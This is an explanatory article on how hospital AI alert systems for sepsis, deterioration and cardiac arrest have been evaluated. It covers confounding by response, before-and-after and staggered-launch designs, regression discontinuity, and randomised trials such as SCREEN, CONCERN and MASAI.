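Researchers can count deaths when hospitals use a model on real patients, but not in experiments with written cases. To find out whether the alerts made a difference, they also have to estimate how many of those patients would have died without them. Alerts are not assigned at random in an observational study, so researchers have to base this estimate on other patients, such as those whose alerts staff did not answer or those who were in hospital before the alerts began. A poorly chosen comparison group can make a useless alert appear to save lives.

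### Comparing answered alerts with unanswered ones

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. When a doctor or nurse opens the record of a patient at risk, a note in the corner of the screen shows the warning and the reasons for it, without blocking other work. The clinician then has to evaluate the alert and confirm it or disagree. About 2,000 clinicians at five hospitals used the system over two years, according to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*.

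The headline refers to a comparison among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18% lower death rate than those whose alert was confirmed later or not at all. Because every patient had an alert, the comparison does not show whether having alerts lowers the death rate. Clinicians also do not choose at random which alerts to confirm promptly, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

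Suppose an alert has no effect on 1,000 patients with sepsis. Half have typical signs, and 10% of them die. The other half have several illnesses that obscure the sepsis, and 20% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the alerts about the typical patients and 40% of the alerts about the others.

| | Typical signs | Unclear signs | All patients | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 400 (40 die) | 200 (40 die) | 600 (80 die) | 13.3% |
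| Not confirmed promptly | 100 (10 die) | 300 (60 die) | 400 (70 die) | 17.5% |

The death rate is 24% lower after prompt confirmation, even though the alert had no effect. This is called confounding by response. Whatever leads staff to answer an alert quickly may also affect whether the patient survives. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the record, such as age and blood pressure, but not for how busy the ward was or how obvious the infection looked at the bedside. The bias can also make prompt responses seem harmful, if staff hurry to the patients who look worst.

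Even if prompt confirmation does save lives, some of those doctors would have acted just as quickly without TREWS. Some hospitals also had an older alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met two general criteria for inflammation and one for organ damage. The hospital needed to know whether patients did better with TREWS than with the pop-up, and comparing confirmed with unconfirmed TREWS alerts doesn't show whether they did.

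Suchi Saria, who led the research on TREWS, also founded the company that develops it. Mark Sendak of Duke, who worked on the rival Sepsis Watch, praised the studies but told Scientific American that he hoped for standardised trials with outside partners who have no stake in the results.

A Korean study has a more severe form of the same weakness. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, tested DeepCARS, a model that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs, on the general wards of Inha University Hospital. Ward staff and the rapid response team could see the alerts in the electronic record. The team reviewed the flagged patients and advised the ward's doctors, who did not have to act on the advice. The researchers grouped the 2,906 patients with an alert by whether anybody had reassessed or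 treated them within 24 hours.

| | Staff acted within 24 hours | No action within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,409 | 1,497 |
| Cardiac arrest on the ward | 1.06% | 2.07% |
| Death in hospital | 1.70% | 2.74% |

The paper calls the patients in the last column the "usual care" group, but usual care would also include the patients in the other column whom doctors would have treated promptly without an alert.

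Timing also biases the comparison, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had reassessed him, fits the definition of the no-action group even though staff had little chance to help him. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests in one group and 31 in the other, so moving eight of the 31 patients to the other group would remove the difference.

The rapid response team worked from 07:00 to 18:00 on weekdays. If an alert came between Friday evening and early Sunday morning, a period covering more than a fifth of the week, no team member would be on duty for the next 24 hours. Patients flagged at those times were probably less likely to get a response, and their wards also had fewer staff. The researchers adjusted for the weekday of admission, which can differ from the day of the alert.

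At the time of the alert, the patients whom staff acted on had worse scores than the others, which is some evidence against the idea that healthier patients simply got more attention. But they had looked better at admission, and the researchers adjusted for the admission score. A patient who suddenly gets worse may be more likely to have a new, treatable problem than one whose vital signs have been poor for days.

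Park and colleagues also report that arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff took 20 to 24 hours to act as when they acted within four. Delay may have harmed those patients, but in some of the late cases staff may have acted only because the patient had visibly got worse by then. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, and the team registered the study in November 2024, almost a year after it ended.

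### Comparing patients before and after the launch

Researchers can avoid confounding by response if they compare all eligible patients from before and after the alert system's launch, whether or not anyone responded to an alert. But anything else that changed between the two periods can then confound the comparison.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER, a model in use at two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health. The alert goes to the patient's nurse, who decides whether to tell the physician. The hospital chose nurses because they open patients' charts often, while a physician with 15 to 20 patients might not open the right chart in time. COMPOSER marks a case as indeterminate if the patient's data differ too much from its training data, which the developers say prevents many false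 alarms. It raised about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and nurses chose to notify the physician immediately in just over half of cases.

The study covered 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 in the 145 days after it. The researchers also used a statistical model of past trends, seasons and patients' illnesses to forecast what would have happened without the alerts.

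| | Before | Forecast without alerts | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The paper reports a fall in the death rate of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives saved, which is the difference between the forecast and actual rates in the last two columns. The actual rate was only 0.8 points, or about nine lives, below the rate in the first column, so more than half of the reported benefit depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. Such a rise is plausible because the period after the launch, December to April, included most of a winter. But the forecast was uncertain, with a range from 9.8% to 13.0%, and the lower end is close to the actual death rate.

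More patients may also have received a sepsis diagnosis. The hospitals recorded 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it, or about 110 additional patients in total. If all of these patients had mild sepsis and survived, the death rate among the rest would have been 10.5%, slightly higher than before. It is unlikely that all of them were mild cases, because blood lactate and organ-damage scores at the onset of sepsis were the same in both periods. Winter infections could also account for some of the increase.

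Recommended care improved at both departments, but deaths fell significantly only at the one in the hospital that serves many poorer patients. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alerts saved lives by speeding up antibiotics, since patients received them sooner when the nurse chose to notify the physician. In their example of an 80-year-old man, the expected wait was 7.7 hours if the nurse notified the physician and 14.5 hours if she recorded that she suspected no infection. This comparison is again confounded by response, because nurses notify the physician when an infection looks obvious, and physicians treat obvious infections sooner.

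A larger before-and-after study comes from RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group that uses the Epic Deterioration Index. This model scores patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of serious decline from any cause, not only sepsis. In February 2023 the group set up a committee to check how often the alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the committee found the system too sensitive, adjusted it and settled on three tiers: green for scores up to 30, yellow for 31 to 59 and red for 60 or more.

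The system texts each red alert, with the main reason for it, to the rapid response team. The team then assesses the patient and decides whether to intervene. The committee bypassed the bedside nurse and the patient's own doctor to spare them paperwork and avoid delay. After a pilot at one hospital in May 2023 and tests at three more, the whole group began using the alerts in March 2024.

The results appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in July 2026 and cover 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports these figures:

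| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among high-risk patients | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. Measured differences between the patients in the two periods therefore account for part of the improvement, and unmeasured differences may account for more.

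An 18% fall in the odds of death would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. About 12 more patients in every 100 received a rapid response call. If the additional calls alone were responsible, there was one fewer death for every three or four additional patients seen, which would be a remarkable result for a bedside assessment. Several things probably contributed. The team may have arrived sooner for patients who would have had a call anyway, and staff had training in recognising decline. The group was also finishing its move to Epic's record system while it introduced the alerts, and death rates may already have been falling.

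The researchers credit the combination of education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages to the team. Because the launch was staged, they could have compared hospitals that had the alerts with those that did not yet have them, but the published death rates compare only before and after. By autumn 2024, before any peer review, the group estimated that the tool had saved about 100 lives. Its chief medical officer told Becker's Hospital Review that he could not see the group ever going back, which makes a later test in which some patients go without alerts unlikely.

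A second Korean study, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), examined the use of DeepCARS across 164,761 admissions to three smaller hospitals that could not afford a rapid response team. Bedside nurses and doctors saw an alert next to the patient's vital signs, but the system sent no messages and no rule required a response. Cardiac arrests on the wards were nevertheless 21% less common after the launch, and deaths in hospital were 15% less common, after adjustment for differences between patients.

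The three hospitals started using the model at different times, but the periods with and without it overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024, so the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year. Any general improvement after the study began in January 2022, during the pandemic, would therefore be counted as an effect of the model. When the researchers compared similar patients from the same hospital and year, deaths were still lower with the model, but the result for arrests was inconclusive. Staff did not start intensive treatment or stronger antibiotics significantly sooner, so the study does little to explain how an alert that nobody had to answer could have prevented so many deaths.

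In the Inha study, the "controls" were the patients whose alerts staff had not acted on. Kim and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a controlled trial that showed a 35% reduction in deaths.

### Allowing for trends

*Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, published by Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues in February 2026, provides a rough test of how far to trust a simple before-and-after result. It covers four English trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, all of which had built sepsis alerts into their electronic records. Most such alerts use simple scores based on vital signs rather than machine learning. They warn the patient's clinicians, who must then assess the patient and decide on antibiotics. The arrangements differed between trusts.

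Deaths among patients with serious infections fell at all four trusts after the alerts began. The researchers then projected the earlier trend in the death rate forward and adjusted for patient mix and admission patterns. Only one trust still had a statistically significant fall linked to the alerts. The other three may have had a benefit too small to detect, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted all four as successes. The New Jersey result could also shrink under the same analysis.

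A comparison group from the same period accounts for trends more directly, because a mild winter or a new treatment guideline affects both groups. At St Michael's Hospital in Toronto, a deterioration model alerted doctors and nurses on the general medicine wards, who were supposed to reassess the patient. Researchers compared the change in deaths there with the change on specialist wards without the alerts. Deaths fell on the general medicine wards, but the estimated difference between the two changes was too imprecise to show that the alerts were the reason.

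Such estimates need many patients because they combine the uncertainty of four death rates. Suppose each of the four groups contains 4,000 stays and about 2% of patients die. The 95% margin of error on the controlled estimate is then about plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. If alerts cut deaths by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%, the study would probably not detect the difference. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, reviewed ten evaluations of machine-learning tools that nurses use or help to run, and found that several of the controlled estimates were null or imprecise. They excluded uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons, reasoning that these cannot establish an effect.

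### The staggered launch at Kaiser Permanente

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes a deterioration model called Advance Alert Monitor. The health care group Kaiser Permanente introduced it at 19 of its 21 hospitals in Northern California between August 2016 and February 2019, and had enough patients for a precise estimate of the alerts' effect. The model calculates every hour the risk that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and raises an alert at a risk of 8%.

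Ward staff never saw the scores, because the group wanted to protect them from alert fatigue. Each alert went through several people:

1. A specially trained nurse working remotely reviewed the patient's record.
2. She contacted the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assessed the patient on the ward.
3. The rapid response nurse contacted the patient's physician, who could start a rescue plan, arrange an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.
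4. The remote nurse kept following the patient and checked that staff had completed the agreed steps.

The rapid response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no patients of their own. At Duke, by contrast, nobody screened the Sepsis Watch alerts before a nurse phoned the physician.

The hospitals started the program at different times, so some had it while others were still waiting. The researchers used past records to calculate scores for patients at the waiting hospitals and identify those who would have had an alert. They compared 15,487 stays that had an alert backed by a response system with 28,462 stays in which the score crossed the threshold but the program was not yet running. The analysis included every patient whose score crossed the threshold, whether or not a nurse or doctor acted, which rules out the kind of confounding in the TREWS comparison.

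Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower where the program was running (uncertainty range 10% to 22%), after adjustment for trends over time, differences between hospitals and how ill the patients were. This amounts to 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients, according to Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

The launch order was mostly not random. The three hospitals with the most expected deaths and emergencies went first, in a random order among themselves, and managers scheduled the other 16 by geography and by when staff were available to set up the program. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the first launch, so the estimate is still partly a before-and-after comparison. The researchers had planned to count deaths over 90 days but shortened this to 30 because the organisation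 wanted an early answer. These limitations are unlikely to explain the whole effect, and the study remains the best observational evidence that an alert program can reduce deaths.

It is less clear which part of the program was responsible for the benefit. Kim and colleagues note that Kaiser Permanente substantially increased its rapid response staff at the same time. Nurses who have no assigned patients and can go to anyone in trouble might prevent some deaths even without a model. The study also can't show whether having remote nurses review the alerts first was better than sending them straight to the rapid response nurse, because no hospital did the latter.

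### Patients just above and just below the threshold

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied four medical units at Stanford Hospital that used the Epic Deterioration Index, drawing their comparison group from the same wards and months. When a patient's score reached 65, the patient's nurse and physician both received an alert prompting them to hold a short structured meeting and go through a checklist of possible causes. The alert did not require any particular treatment.

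The researchers used regression discontinuity, a method that compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold of 65. A patient whose score peaks at 65.5 is hardly any sicker than one whose score peaks at 64.5, but only the first triggers an alert. If the rate of bad outcomes changes gradually with the score but drops suddenly at 65, the alert is the likely cause. The researchers fitted a line to the outcomes on each side of the threshold, using the 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of it, and measured the gap between the lines at 65.

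| Outcome | Change at the threshold, in percentage points | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Any of these or death in hospital | −7.0 | −16.6 to +2.6 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to +5.6 |

The researchers ran the same analysis on patients whom the model had scored without alerting clinicians, and found no significant gap at a score of 65. Age and earlier illnesses did not change abruptly at that score either. These checks make it unlikely that some other difference between the two groups produced the result.

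The result in the first row is barely statistically significant, however, and the effect became uncertain when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold. They also sorted patients by their highest score during the stay, which early treatment can change. For example, prompt treatment at a score of 66 might stop a patient from reaching 80. The researchers looked for signs that this had distorted the scores near the threshold and found none. The estimate applies to patients with scores near 65, and those who reach 85 might benefit more or not at all.

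The main outcome is also hard to interpret, because a rapid response call counts as a failure. In New Jersey, calls rose by half, and the hospitals believe the alerts saved lives through these extra calls. At Stanford, fewer calls could mean that the meeting prevented patients from getting worse, or that the nurse and physician, already together at the bedside, no longer needed to call anyone. Transfers to intensive care fell by 7.5 points, which would be better evidence that patients benefited, but that result on its own could be due to chance.

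### Response arrangements and model accuracy

Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies of AI tools in hospitals and clinics. They conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do about it as on the model's accuracy. The table lists the arrangements at each place.

| Place | Who saw the alert first | Expected response | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | Doctors and nurses who opened the record | Confirm or reject the alert | 18% lower after prompt confirmation |
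| Inha, South Korea | Ward staff and rapid response team | Team reviews, ward doctors decide | Lower if staff acted |
| UC San Diego | Emergency nurse | Decide whether to tell the physician | Lower than forecast |
| New Jersey | Rapid response team | Assess the patient | 18% lower odds |
| Three smaller Korean hospitals | Bedside nurses and doctors | None required | 15% lower |
| Four NHS trusts | Clinicians, varying by trust | Varied | Clear fall at one trust |
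| Toronto | Ward doctors and nurses | Reassess the patient | Unclear |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse | Review, then pass to rapid response nurse | 16% lower |
| Stanford | Patient's nurse and physician | Meeting and checklist | No clear change |

Some of this evidence fits the conclusion. Kaiser Permanente's model had a sensitivity of only 49% at its alert threshold, and Stanford chose a threshold at which sensitivity and PPV were both 20%. Neither model was exceptionally accurate, but both hospitals had planned in detail what staff should do after an alert, and both reported some improvement. In the NHS interviews, staff said that alerts worked better where an emergency outreach team was available day and night and where they did not have to divide their attention among several alert systems.

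Mirugwe contrasts TREWS with Epic's sepsis model. Staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, while clinicians evaluated 89% of those from TREWS. He attributes TREWS's higher rate to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, but concedes that the two systems also differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them.

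The smaller Korean hospitals are the main counterexample. They reported fewer deaths even though they had no rapid response team, no additional staff and no required response. The study's design is too weak to show whether the response arrangement matters less than Taj and colleagues think, or whether the drop in deaths was part of a general improvement that the model didn't cause.

Stanford and New Jersey both used the Epic Deterioration Index, with thresholds of 65 and 60, which seems to make their results more directly comparable. Stanford alerted the patient's own nurse and physician and saw no clear change in deaths, while New Jersey alerted the rapid response team and reported a fall of 4.5 percentage points. Stanford's uncertainty range for deaths runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 5.6, so its data are compatible with a fall as large as New Jersey's. The two results therefore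 do not conflict, and the systems may have had the same effect on deaths despite alerting different staff.

Models' accuracy is much easier to compare than the arrangements for responding to their alerts. Researchers can run several models on the same past records, as Edelson (2024) did with the Epic Deterioration Index and five other scores on 362,926 stays at seven Yale hospitals. But past records can't show how a patient would have fared if the alert had gone to somebody else. None of the studies in the table changed the response arrangement while keeping the model, threshold and staffing the same, so they cannot isolate its effect.

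A large hospital group could test whether it matters who receives red alerts by sending those for a random half of its patients to the rapid response team and the rest to the bedside nurse. If about 20% of flagged patients die, the trial would need roughly 6,000 flagged patients in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in mortality. The New Jersey study included nearly twice the 12,000 patients needed in total.

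## Randomised trials of models with a clinical response

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random to have their clinicians see a model's output or not. A difference in deaths can't come from staff answering some alerts and not others, or from a hospital launching its alerts in a year when fewer patients would have died anyway. But randomising individual patients can make the model's effect harder to detect, because a nurse who gets alerts about half her patients may start to look after the other half differently.

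Researchers often randomise groups of patients. In a cluster-randomised trial, they randomly assign whole wards, hospitals or other groups to have the model or go without it. In a stepped-wedge trial, all groups start without the model and switch to it in a random order until all have it.

This makes each patient less informative, because patients on one ward share staff and habits. If a ward has n patients and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards, those patients are worth about

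n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With 350 patients and a ρ of only 0.01, that is 78. A trial can include tens of thousands of patients and still give a vague answer.

### A three-sign rule on Saudi wards

Arabi and colleagues tested a crude rule called qSOFA in SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The rule uses breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and it raised an alert when two of the three were abnormal within 12 hours. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, and the hospital expected them to acknowledge it and document what they did. The electronic record then guided them through an assessment and suggested tests and treatment. On wards that had not yet started using the alerts, the rule ran without notifying staff.

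Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive care trials, gives the results for 60,055 admissions.

| | Alerts shown | Alerts silent | Adjusted effect of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk |
| Drugs to support blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 14% lower risk |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher odds |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
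| *C. difficile* bowel infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

The two death rates are almost identical, and the 15% reduction (uncertainty range 7% to 23%) appears only after adjustment. In a stepped-wedge trial, most of the time with alerts comes later than the time without them. SCREEN overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. If the death rate without alerts had risen from 3.1% early in the trial to 3.7% later, for example, alerts that cut deaths by 15% would have kept it at about 3.1%, and an unadjusted comparison would have found no difference. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the estimated benefit depends entirely on the adjustment being correct.

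The size of the effect is also hard to explain by what staff did. The adjusted figure implies that without the alerts, about 1,100 patients in the alert group would have died instead of 937, a difference of about 165 lives. Of the 4,299 patients who had a visible alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those whose alert was silent, or about 325 additional patients. New antibiotics were given at some point in the stay to 80.8% of the visible-alert group and 72.2% of the silent-alert group, or about 370 additional patients. Saving one life for about every two additional patients treated would be extraordinary. Either the alerts helped in ways not captured by these figures, such as by prompting earlier antibiotics for people who would have had them anyway, or the adjusted estimate is too high.

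Readers who trust the adjusted fall in deaths should also take the adjusted harms seriously. By the same calculation, the alerts led about 200 more patients to start dialysis or a similar treatment. Some of them might otherwise have died before starting it. If the alerts led to more antibiotic use, that could explain the rise in *C. difficile*, an infection that often follows antibiotic treatment.

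If SCREEN's estimate for deaths is right, three bedside signs and an organised response did about as well as Kaiser Permanente's program, which used a more complex model and was associated with a 16% reduction in deaths. A hospital's alerts may therefore help even without a sophisticated model. But SCREEN compared the rule with no alerts, not with a better model, so accuracy could still matter.

### Two ways of showing a risk of deterioration

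A nurse who is worried about a patient checks on them more often and may type a comment beside their vital signs. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that other staff rarely read these comments, even though a nurse's concern is a valid reason to act before the vital signs change. The CONCERN model looks for these signs of worry in the electronic record. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it uses the timing and frequency of nurses' assessments to produce an hourly risk score. Its designers wanted doctors and nurses to have the same understanding of the patient's condition.

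CONCERN is designed to learn what nurses already suspect, because the doctor may not know it, although validation studies treat this kind of learning as a flaw. The model therefore depends on how nurses keep records. If a hospital told its nurses to chart every patient more often, it would need to check the score.

The trial randomised 74 units in two health systems. NEJM Clinician reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the model and 0.95% in units without it, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports 60,893 hospital encounters in total, about half of them with the model, which implies roughly 120 fewer deaths.

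*Nature Medicine* later published a correction to the paper. The original paper reported 11.2% shorter stays with the model. The corrected figure is 4% (uncertainty range 1% to 7%), according to a review by Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*. The 35.6% reduction in the risk of death that the informatics association AMIA reported comes from the original paper. Yin and colleagues, who use the corrected length of stay, still describe the risk of death as lower.

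A correction removed almost two-thirds of one effect, which is a reason to be careful with the others. The reduction in deaths is also more than twice as large as SCREEN's or Kaiser Permanente's, although it came from showing clinicians a score. However, the researchers had named deaths and length of stay as outcomes before the trial, and Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) published the protocol, in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, more than three years before the results.

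Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose in the units with the model, while deaths fell. Doctors may have moved patients sooner, in which case the extra transfers would be part of the benefit.

By contrast, patients in a second trial of a displayed score did no better when the score was shown. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested CoMET at the University of Virginia. The trial was set in acute heart care, according to the title of its protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*. CoMET shows a patient's estimated risk of deterioration on a screen, and staff had to look at the screen to learn of a change in risk.

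However, moving patients between beds seriously biased the trial. Only some beds had the display, and Yin and colleagues report that clinicians preferred to move patients who seemed sicker into those beds. The researchers stopped counting a patient's outcomes after a move, so the beds without the display would have lost some of their sickest patients before anything bad happened to them. This makes the display look worse than it was. The moves suggest that staff valued the display, but the biased comparison can't reliably show whether they were right.

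The CONCERN and CoMET trials differed in their models, patients, size and quality, and any of these could account for their different results. The comparison therefore doesn't show that CONCERN worked because it gave doctors new information, or that CoMET failed because nobody had to act on it.

### Faster antibiotics in emergency departments

Taj and colleagues report the results of a Thai trial in the emergency department of one large hospital. The trial compared patients with sepsis whose clinicians had a machine-learning alert with patients who received standard care, and its measure of success was treatment time.

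| | Alert | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 256 | 318 |
| Antibiotics within one hour | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| Antibiotics within three hours | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Median time to antibiotics | 46 minutes | 50 minutes |

Four minutes would hardly affect anyone's chance of survival. The more important change is that the share of patients who waited more than three hours fell by half, from 11.0% to 5.5%. An alert should help these patients most, since doctors seem to have recognised most of the others quickly without one.

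The trial was cluster-randomised, but a simple comparison of the percentages that ignores clustering gives the published significance levels (P = 0.04 and P = 0.02), so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The trial was also far too small to detect an effect on deaths. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025) note in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* that it took place in a single department, so it can't show how the alert would perform elsewhere.

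A randomised trial of 598 patients with sepsis at one US emergency department found a bigger change. It combined a warning flag in the electronic record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. Taj and colleagues reported that the median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and that patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The pharmacist may have removed a delay that an alert to the doctor would have left in place. But the US hospital also had much more room to improve, because its usual wait was more than three times as long as the Thai hospital's. The two trials can't distinguish between these explanations, because the US one didn't test the flag without the pharmacist.

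### A warning of death that named no disease

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in Taiwan with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. A deep-learning model used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate the risk of death from any cause. If the score was higher than that of 95% of the general population, the physician received a report and a warning message, with no explanation of why the patient was at risk. About a tenth of the emergency and ward patients scored above this threshold.

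| | Alert | No alert | Hazard ratio (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 90 days, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Deaths within 90 days, high-risk ECGs | – | – | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) |
| Deaths from heart disease, high-risk ECGs | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.56) |

A hazard ratio compares the rate of death over time in the two groups, and a value below 1 favours the alert. The range in the first row only just excludes 1, which would mean no effect. But the benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk tracings, as expected if the alerts caused it, because doctors received no warning about the other patients. The researchers compared all high-risk patients in both groups, whether or not a doctor responded, which avoids confounding by response.

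The very large difference in the third row is based on very few deaths. If about 800 patients in each group had a high-risk tracing, 0.2% is one or two deaths and 2.4% is about 19. A few more or fewer deaths would change the ratio substantially.

Patients with high-risk tracings received more intensive care when their doctor had the alert, which could plausibly have reduced deaths. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully know how the alert worked. In the group without alerts, patients with high scores also died more often from cancer and sepsis, so a high score could only show that a patient needed attention, and the doctor still had to find out what was wrong. Thirteen of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the algorithm.

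### A score that decides how many people review

In all these trials, one group had the model's output and the other didn't. MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening program, also changed how much human review each patient received. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. In the intervention group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the program's output while reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

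*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it, while doing 44% less reading. A cut of that size leaves about 1.12 readings per examination instead of two, so only about one examination in eight went to a second radiologist. False positives did not increase significantly. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, they made up 1.5% of examinations in both groups, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

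Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better measure because they include cancers that radiologists missed. The group with the program had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed this as a non-inferiority comparison, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The result supports the claim that women were no worse off when most examinations had a single reader, but it does not establish that the program prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was significantly higher with the program, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

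The additional cancers could have come from using the score to decide how many people read each image, or from showing radiologists which images to be suspicious of. Two people still read the riskiest images. A trial group in which radiologists saw the scores and two people still read every image would have separated the two effects.

MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. On past Norwegian examinations, that version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The two versions did about equally well on interval cancers, giving the top score to 45.0% and 44.5% of them. In MASAI, examinations below the top score had one reader, so about 13% of the cancers found by screening would have had one reader with the old version and 6.5% with the new. The upgrade looks like an improvement, but it changes which women get a second reader, and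 MASAI did not test the new division.

### Why the pooled result is inconclusive

In September 2026, Yin and colleagues published a network meta-analysis, which compares several kinds of intervention by measuring each against a common alternative, here standard care. The review found 28 randomised trials on wards and in emergency departments, but only six contributed to each main result.

| Compared with standard care | Odds ratio for death | Odds ratio for transfer to intensive care |
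|---|---|---|
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) | 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52) |
| Rule-based alerts | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) | 1.20 (0.56 to 2.59) |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.28) |

An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers than with standard care. The odds ratio of 1.22 for deaths with predictive models points to more deaths, but its range of 0.61 to 2.31 is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect. At a hospital where 3% of patients die under standard care, that range corresponds to a death rate between 1.9% and 6.7% with the model. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in every comparison as very low.

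The main reason is that the trials with good results are mostly missing from these figures.

| Trial | Place in the review | Likely or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | Additional analysis of rule-based alerts | Counted deaths up to 90 days, while the main analysis stopped at 30 |
| CONCERN | Reported separately | Combined intensive care with other units |
| Thai sepsis alert | Separate analysis of time to antibiotics | Took place in an emergency department |
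| Taiwanese ECG alert | Outside the main analysis | Reported a hazard ratio over 90 days |

Only two trials remain for predictive models. One is the Virginia trial, whose flaw probably made the display look worse. The other is a 2014 trial in which Kollef and colleagues sent automated alerts to a rapid response team. Each exclusion is defensible, because combining different outcomes and settings can produce a precise estimate that doesn't answer a clear question. But after all the exclusions, the resulting figure provides little evidence about predictive models in general.

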